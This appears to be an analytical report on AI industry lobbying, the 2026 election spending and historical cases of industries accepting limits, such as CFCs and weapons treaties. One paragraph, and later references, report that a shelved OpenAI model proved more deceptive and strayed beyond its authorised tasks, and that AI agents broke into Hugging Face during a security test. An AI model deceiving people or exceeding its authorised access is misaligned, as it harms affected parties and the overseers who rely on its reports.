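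The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is partly right, because developers sell the same model in every state and conflicting rules would be expensive. But New York changed its law to match California's, so the two best-known laws on frontier models conflict very little. Whether pre-emption would help the public depends mostly on what the federal law requires. The ban proposed in 2025 would have suspended state laws without setting a federal safety standard.

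In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and its extra duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They got part of what they asked for. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The delay is sixteen months for most of these systems.

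The rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, had already begun to apply in August 2025. The EU had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards for companies to follow weren't ready. The same amendment banned apps that generate fake nude images, so legislators were not simply giving the industry what it wanted. But the delay gives companies more time to campaign for weaker duties.

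### Two networks with opposite aims

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give any to candidates. Two networks of these committees did most of the AI industry's campaign spending in 2026.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, supports light regulation under a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). Its Think Big arm is for Democrats and its American Mission arm is for Republicans. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*,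 2026).

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to oppose it and also has an arm for each party. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on its other work and use more of its other donations for elections.

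Some of this money is hard to trace. Each network includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, according to a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws. Once Anthropic, a large developer, backed regulation, opponents of regulation could no longer present the industry as united.

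### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its main target, and groups that favour regulation defended him. Published totals for this race differ considerably. The table gives four, in order, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, the Associated Press story *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), Rogelberg and Sataua.

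| Date of the count | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted on Bores's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | Three groups |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | Groups with some Anthropic money |
| June 26, after the vote | $8 million | $19 million | All groups that favour AI safety rules |
| November 4 | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million | Public First only |

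The figures against Bores differ only because Leading the Future kept spending until the vote. The last two figures in his favour differ because they count different groups. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, paid for a separate group that supported Bores. It had spent $1.9 million by early June, and by June 17 Larsen had pledged another $3.5 million, which would account for most of the gap between $15 million and $19 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers only the two networks and implies that Public First spent about $13 million, somewhat less than Sataua's figure. AI groups therefore spent about $27 million, more than two thirds of it for Bores. Sataua's total of more than $40 million for the race includes other outside money, such as $10 million from Michael Bloomberg in support of Micah Lasher.

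Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote and Bores came second. Lasher was the favourite, had also campaigned on AI safety, and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so the result was less of a victory for Leading the Future than it appears. In the victory speech Lasher told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that the result would frighten other candidates away from the subject of AI. Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

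A politician deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill might still notice that Bores lost. Kovacevich thought both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians, with Leading the Future warning that it would attack anyone who pushed for regulation without consulting the industry, and Public First promising to defend those who did. If the threat works, some bills will never be introduced, an effect that can't be measured from election results.

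### What $79 million bought in November

AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $50 million benefited Democrats and $29 million benefited Republicans. The Bores primary accounts for around half of the Democratic share, because money spent against Bores counts as helping the other Democrats in the race.

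By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. This record can be misleading, because a super PAC can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

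The AI networks mostly stayed out of close races in the autumn. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October. Sledge found that contested general election races had received just 5 percent of their direct spending. Leading the Future could have spent more, since it had $34 million in the bank on October 26. The table shows the results of seven of the races, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

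| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's American Mission and a pro-data-center group | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |
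| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

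The AI groups spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive race that autumn. The winner, Annie Andrews, used the spending against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

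A simpler explanation for most of these results is that Democrats did well that night. They took control of both chambers of Congress (Gil (2026), in *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*) and won all six races in the table in which they ran. The Republicans Public First backed also did badly, except Ricketts, whose opponent was an independent. Also, most of the networks' advertising was about subjects such as health care and the cost of living, so voters who saw it were seldom choosing between positions on AI.

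### Forty defeats for data centers

Voters judged data centers more directly, choosing the more restrictive side in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where some towns banned all data centers and others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts of power. In an advisory vote in Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent opposed letting the city council approve data centers for AI (Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*).

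Opponents worried about electricity, water, noise and land. Because these problems affect people who live near a site, those people are easier to organise than the general public, as are the neighbours of planned reactors. The votes are weaker evidence of whether Americans would support rules on dangerous models, and towns where few people objected to data centers probably held no vote. Local bans may slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but developers can build elsewhere.

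It is unclear how many people base their vote on AI itself. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey from before the June primary in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue. In a poll taken just after the November election, more than half of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. The second poll included data centers and did not rank AI against other issues, so comparing the two does not show how much opinion changed.

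### What the election says about money

These results fit Culpepper's finding that business loses much of its advantage once voters pay attention. The industry's clearest victory, the veto of SB 1047, had come from a single official's decision. When the industry spent openly on elections, opponents campaigned against its money, and Leading the Future retreated to safer seats.

They are weak evidence that campaign money has stopped working, though. Super PACs choose which races to enter, so their success rate doesn't show how candidates would have done without them. It also doesn't show what the winners will do in office. Sledge suggested that the aim of spending on safe seats might be to gain a few allies in Congress who can block a bill. That would suit Leading the Future, which can tolerate delay in Congress more easily than Public First can, at least if states don't regulate AI themselves.

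The industry also paid for both sides. In late June, Rogelberg put spending at nearly $28 million by groups that favour stricter rules and $22 million by their opponents. A contest between two rich factions can't show how AI companies would do against opponents without industry money.

### Why would a company ask for stricter rules?

AI executives have publicly warned that their own products could be dangerous, whereas utilities in the 1950s told the public that reactors were safe. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

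Sincere concern is one explanation. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in early 2021 to found Anthropic because of disagreements over safety, well before there was much revenue to protect. Anthropic has also accepted losses for its principles, most clearly in its dispute with the Pentagon, and its draft federal bill would let a court block Anthropic's models as well as other companies'. But it kept building more capable models throughout, and a company can believe its warnings and still overestimate how much safer it is than its rivals.

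In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, but its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test in July, so another failure could have been very expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the decision seems to have delayed OpenAI's next release by weeks.

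Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its rivals. Citation Needed reports that some accuse it of pushing policies that would help its business. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the two networks' antagonism mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. These suspicions fit Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. But the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the law does little to keep small firms out. Any advantage it gives Anthropic would be over other large developers, because Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework and had less to change.

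Companies may also accept a mild law to avoid a harsh one. The microbiologists of 1977 did something similar when they supported national rules to avoid stricter local ones. Leading the Future says that it supports regulation but that Congress should take the lead, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that it was important to settle the rules "now and urgently". Wanting to avoid harsher laws explains why a group that opposes state laws asks for a federal one. It doesn't explain why Anthropic supported state laws and so gave up the chance of having no rules at all. It also doesn't fully explain the attack on Bores, whose law was mild by the time it was final. Leading the Future seems to care about who writes the rules as well as how strict they are.

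The three motives can coexist, and their strength probably varies between companies. The best evidence of sincerity would be a company's support for a rule that blocked its own next model but left a rival's on sale, which no large developer has yet given.

### Does delay have victims?

Supporters of rapid development say that slowing AI would kill people by delaying cures. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Both men stand to gain from rapid progress, but they could still be right.

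About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in roughly 600,000 more deaths. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 14,000. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by about 0.4 percentage points. Many researchers who worry about extinction put the total risk well above 0.4 percent, but nobody knows how much of it a year's delay would remove, and a pause that only one country observed might remove none.

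Much of the delay in medicine also has nothing to do with AI regulation. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave a drug for lung scarring, which it had found with AI, to the first patient in a final-stage trial. The trial's lead investigator expects approval in three or four years if all goes well. A pause in training larger models would not slow that trial, though it could postpone the discovery of later drugs. Laws like California's don't delay models much, so the argument about delay is much stronger against a ban than against the rules companies have fought.

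### Courts, employees and the next Congress

States have begun to sue. In October 2026 eight attorneys general accused OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, following a similar suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In November California also sued, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

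These cases put pressure on a company without a vote in Congress, so its lobbyists have no bill to block. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and even a company as rich as OpenAI could not pay for the damage from a global catastrophe.

Employees can object earlier. In 2024 more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, although several of those companies opposed it. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some thought training should stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. Employees who own shares lose money if their company stops, so their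 worries deserve more weight than similar worries from a competitor. They are also hard to replace, which gives them some of the influence that virologists had over their funders.

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far surpasses human abilities, along with systems that show listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. The magazine *Reason* objected that it would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill has not passed, but in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, though they would need a two-thirds majority in each to override a veto by President Trump. Even a ban with little chance of becoming law might make the companies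 more willing to accept audits or licences.

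## When have those who profit from a hazardous technology accepted limits on it?

AI companies have so far accepted only laws that cost them little. A few industries and governments have accepted much stricter limits, including the end of a product or a weapon. The best-documented example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, filled insulating foam with bubbles and cleaned electronic circuits. They were cheap, did not burn and were barely toxic.

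In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen but survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone at that height absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops.

### DuPont resists, then changes its mind twice

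The American chemical company DuPont owned about a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Until then it wanted Congress to wait, which in effect put the burden of proof on its critics. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans.

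Companies that used CFCs began dropping them before the law required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax removed them from its sprays, and other brands followed. The United States soon banned most aerosol uses, but most European governments did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result. DuPont learned that it could lose business to foreign rivals if only one country regulated CFCs.

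In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against them. Then the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It now stopped funding them, because nobody would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal.

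In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence the next summer and concluded that growing production of CFCs would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont came out in favour of a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate danger, but said that CFC use was rising again and that scientists might need decades to work out how much was safe. It also said that substitutes could be available in large amounts within about five years if customers had a reason to buy them.

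In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty and the US Senate approved it unanimously, according to later testimony by Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator.

The second change was more abrupt. In early March 1988, after three senators had reminded DuPont of its old promise, its chairman, Richard Heckert, said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. In mid-March, an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3 percent over parts of the United States and Europe. Days later, DuPont called for a complete phase-out of CFCs, which brought in $600 million a year (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, Los Angeles Times, 1988).

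### Commercial gain or response to evidence?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests when it accepted limits on CFCs. Its main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the skill to make them. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so customers would hardly notice the higher cost.

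A rough calculation with invented profit margins shows why a CFC producer might accept a ban. A company that sells $600 million of CFCs a year at a 3 percent margin earns $18 million. Suppose a ban halves demand but the substitute sells for five times the price. Sales rise to $1.5 billion, and at a 10 percent margin the company earns $150 million a year. The extra profit would recover an investment of $500 million, roughly what DuPont eventually spent, in about four years. But the company gains only if no rival can keep selling the cheaper CFCs.

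Rules that applied only in the United States were therefore the worst outcome for DuPont, and by 1986 its managers thought strict ones were coming. The threat was credible because, as Sunstein notes in a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if other countries did nothing. An international treaty was slower than domestic rules and fairer to American producers.

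Expired patents explain less of the industry's support for the CFC treaty than critics suggest. The hostile case study *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, then head of the UN's environment programme, who thought the industry backed the treaty because CFCs no longer had patent protection. But companies first sold CFCs around 1930, so the original patents had lapsed decades before 1986. DuPont officials also denied that patents had influenced them. New patents were probably a stronger attraction. ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* reports that DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents on one family of substitutes by the end of 1989.

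Some accounts even suggest that DuPont had a substitute ready. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes and comparing the counts with those for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent after 1987, or 135 percent by a more cautious method. The rise was gradual. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed the treaty. Substitutes could also fail late in development, as one promising solvent did when it poisoned laboratory animals (Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

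DuPont said it followed the science. Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC business, defended the phase-out in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* as a response to recent scientific advances. Another executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The timing in 1988 supports this explanation, because the company reversed an explicit refusal within days of new measurements. The timing in 1986 supports it less well, because nobody had yet established what caused the ozone hole.

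Neither the science nor the prospect of selling substitutes is enough to explain why DuPont accepted limits on CFCs. The French producer Atochem had access to the same science in 1987 and opposed the Montreal Protocol until the end of the negotiations. European firms still sold CFCs for aerosols and suspected that DuPont was ahead of them on substitutes. DuPont could have developed substitutes in 1981, but it gave up when the evidence looked weak and regulation looked unlikely. Substitutes became worth developing once the science made regulation likely.

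DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water, and Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs and limited some substitutes because they also damaged ozone.

### Trade terms and a fund

The Montreal Protocol made it costly for a country to stay out. The original text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to ban imports of products that contained them. Members also had to consider banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as circuit boards. A country that stayed out could therefore not take over the market that members were giving up.

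Developing countries needed a different inducement. Rich countries used more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, and China and India saw no reason to pay for a problem they had not caused. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000 and to create a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* set the fund at $160 million over three years, plus up to $80 million as more countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The rich countries protected DuPont by refusing to make companies license their technology. The fund has since given $4.5 billion in grants (Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*), and in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it unspent from earlier years.

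The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributes its size to unusual winds. The agency still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Leaks of chemicals that factories use to make other products could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

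The Montreal Protocol worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, than for CFCs. American strawberry and tomato growers had no replacement they considered as good, and the US government won them exemptions that lasted for years after the 2005 deadline. The growers were subject to the same treaty and similar trade terms as CFC makers, so the lack of a good substitute probably explains much of the difference.

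### Germ weapons and poison gas

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive option, but these weapons had little support in the armed forces. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and officials worried that a successful American programme would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1971 Nixon turned part of the main laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, into a cancer research centre, which gave some of its scientists other work.

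The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Some Soviet weapons scientists had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's decision shows that a military will give up a weapon it doesn't much want, but a treaty without inspections did not restrain a rival that wanted one.

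The chemical industry's record on poison gas is more surprising because the industry first opposed limits and later supported them. In the 1920s American chemical companies and the Army's gas warfare branch helped keep the Senate from ratifying the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. By the 1980s the industry earned almost nothing from such weapons, and Iraq's gas attacks had embarrassed the Western firms that had sold it ingredients. In 1990 two American companies refused to sell the Army a chemical it needed for nerve gas.

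The chemical industry helped to design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, partly to protect its trade secrets. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and the industry's trade association warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the Senate rejected it. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and by July 2023 member countries had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013, but despite inspections it hid part of its stock and used sarin again in 2017.

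Drug companies were much less enthusiastic about inspections under the biological treaty, because inspections might have exposed their secrets without protecting any sales. The United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001, partly for this reason.

### A warning before anyone had a product

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by their molecular shapes, so they might not detect it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

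In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought one was at least ten years away. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

A UNESCO bioethics committee called for a global moratorium on creating mirror organisms in 2025, and the American policy of July 2026 ended federal funding for creating dangerous ones. Neither binds a private laboratory. Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell, would make them much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

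Mirror life is a hopeful case, but restraint has been easy so far because no company sells a mirror organism, no army has asked for one, and chemists can make the useful molecules without one. Restraint will be harder if a laboratory with investors gets close to making one.

### Industries that held out

Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in 2023 that between 63 and 83 percent of the global warming projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon reported from 1977 to 2003 proved accurate. For much of that time, the company stressed uncertainty in public. Oil, coal and car companies also funded the Global Climate Coalition, which campaigned against binding limits on emissions until 2002. The world still gets about four fifths of its energy from fossil fuels.

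Better evidence therefore did not cause DuPont to change its position, although the company said it had. CFCs brought in less than 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, according to Reliable Plant's *DuPont advocates accelerated phaseout of HCFCs*, whereas oil and gas bring in nearly all of an oil company's. Solar and wind power are now often cheaper than fossil fuels for generating electricity, but oil companies have no special advantage in making solar panels, so most of the profit from the substitute goes to other companies. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than ozone policy because its costs would be concentrated.

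Some oil companies have endorsed a tax on carbon. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed an Exxon lobbyist saying that such a tax would never pass and that supporting it gave the company something to talk about. Exxon said the remarks did not represent its position. Paying companies to accept limits has worked better in some places. German power companies agreed to close their coal plants by 2038 in return for about €4.35 billion, and the government promised coal regions up to €40 billion.

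DuPont also resisted limits on the lead additives it sold for petrol, though it had less to gain from those limits. When the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in 1973, DuPont and other makers sued and eventually lost. Lead additives, like CFCs, were a modest part of DuPont's sales. But refiners could replace lead by changing how they made petrol, so a ban gave DuPont no new product to sell.

### Technologies that people chose not to build

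In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, answered the claim that somebody will always build a technology if it is valuable enough. Her examples of restraint include human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering, nuclear power and much medical research. For about three decades, for instance, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills around 500,000 people a year.

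Grace's list refutes the claim in its strongest form. Many countries have refrained from editing the genes of future children without a treaty to enforce this restraint, and China jailed the scientist who had done so in 2018. But Grace was collecting examples of restraint, so the list can't show how often restraint fails. Fracking and genetically modified crops met resistance in some countries and spread in others. Grace also acknowledged that germ and chemical weapons might not be very useful.

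The larger difficulty is that most of these technologies had no rich industry to defend them. The people who would have gained from a strep vaccine were future patients, a diffuse group, and nobody had a profitable business cloning children. Nuclear power is the main exception, but high costs held it back as well as opposition. The list probably also misses some cases of successful restraint, because a technology that people abandon early leaves few records.

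### Which conditions recur?

The table compares the cases in this section with three from earlier sections. "Own substitute" means an alternative that the same people could sell or use. "Small loss" means the limit threatened only a small share of their revenue, or of what they valued. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Own substitute | Small loss | Equal rules for rivals | Liability | Compensation | Visible disaster | Verification | Early date |
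|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted limits** | | | | | | | | |
| CFCs | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| US germ weapons, 1969 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Not needed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mirror life | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear testing | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
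| Asilomar, 1975 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| INPO, 1979 | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Held out** | | | | | | | | |
| Fossil fuels | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| DuPont's lead additives | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Undecided** | | | | | | | | |
| Frontier AI | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |

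Beneficiaries have most often accepted limits when they had little to lose, but a small loss alone hasn't been enough. Lead additives and CFCs were both small businesses for DuPont, yet the company defended CFCs for over a decade before it changed its mind. In every successful case, the beneficiaries also had some way to keep most of what they wanted. The weapons laboratories moved their tests underground and later received the stockpile stewardship program, biologists at Asilomar could use weakened bacteria, and the utilities that founded INPO kept their reactors.

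Equal rules matter most when those who accept limits could lose business to rivals. Nixon could give up germ weapons without such rules because he did not think the weapons would give the Soviet Union much of an advantage. Governments can also agree to a limit without verification, but the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that such an agreement may be worth little.

Liability seems unnecessary, since it clearly mattered only for the utilities. Compensation helped when a group that could block an agreement would otherwise have lost by it, as with the weapons laboratories and developing countries. A disaster is not necessary either, but most of the cases without one came early, before anyone had built a business. Once an industry exists, it usually accepts limits only after a frightening event. These nine cases were chosen by hand and sorted after the fact, so they cannot prove any of this,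 and another selection might show a different pattern.

### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI does not fully meet any of the eight conditions. Lawsuits create only partial liability, and checks on data centres' power use provide only partial verification. The attack on Hugging Face was a visible failure, but it did not cause the mass casualties that might force a change of policy.

How much a company would lose depends on the rule. Testing and audits cost a small share of revenue. If a law stopped companies from training more capable models, they could still sell their existing ones as a partial substitute. But investors have paid for growth, and a rival that kept training would soon have a better product.

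Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so governments that agreed on limits could block sales of both to countries that did not, much as the Montreal Protocol cut off trade in CFCs. That would make the rules more equal, at least until those countries learned to make their own chips. It would not give AI companies a safer product that they could expect to sell at a higher price, as DuPont had.

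It is still early for AI that far surpasses human abilities, as it is for mirror life, because nobody sells either yet. But chemists who want mirror medicines do not need a mirror bacterium, whereas AI companies expect to build such AI by improving the products they already sell.

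## Is it the beneficiaries that make the difference?

DuPont gave up CFCs once it could expect to earn more from their substitutes, so whether a hazard has beneficiaries does not by itself determine how a dispute over it will end. People also make money by building in the path of natural hazards and sometimes resist protective measures, which complicates the contrast with hazardous technologies.

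### Who profits from a flood?

In *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters* (1976), Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner pointed out that disasters had become more frequent over about fifty years, although nothing suggested that the Earth or its climate had become more violent. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable. PreventionWeb's *Why "natural" disasters aren't all that natural* summarises the argument that many disasters happen when a natural hazard meets social vulnerability, including development that ignores local dangers. Rousseau made a similar point in 1756, when he blamed crowding in Lisbon for some of the deaths in the previous year's earthquake.

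Some of this vulnerability is profitable. Suppose a developer builds 100 houses on land with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, and a flood does $100,000 of damage to each house. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, or $3 million over 30 years. A developer who earns $20,000 on each house makes $2 million at the start, and the buyers, their insurers or taxpayers pay for any damage later.

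People also defend this arrangement in politics. In 2012 Congress voted to phase out many of the federal flood insurance subsidies, which let owners in dangerous places pay premiums too low to cover their risk. Homeowners, estate agents and builders objected, and in 2014 Congress reversed or slowed many of the premium increases. But not everyone on dangerous land is profiting. Sapiens' *Natural Disasters Are Less Natural Than You Think* describes people who live, often out of desperation, in low-lying slums where flooding is certain.

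Developers do not want floods and utilities do not want meltdowns, but both earn money from something that makes a disaster possible or worse. Floods are therefore much closer to produced hazards than the word "natural" suggests. This objection does not apply to asteroids, because nobody knows where the next one will land and so nobody can make money by building there, but that also makes them a poor stand-in for natural hazards in general.

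### Solar storms and the power grid

During a solar storm, charged particles from the Sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field creates a voltage along the ground, which drives currents through long power lines and into transformers. These currents can overheat the transformers or make the whole grid unstable. In 1989 a storm left Quebec without power for about nine hours.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the American transmission grid, ordered the first standards against geomagnetic storms in *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2013). It told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them. Utilities help to draft NERC's standards and vote on them. In a statement the same day, Commissioner Norris (2013) said he hoped the work would leave a record of costs so that the public could understand the trade-offs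 ahead.

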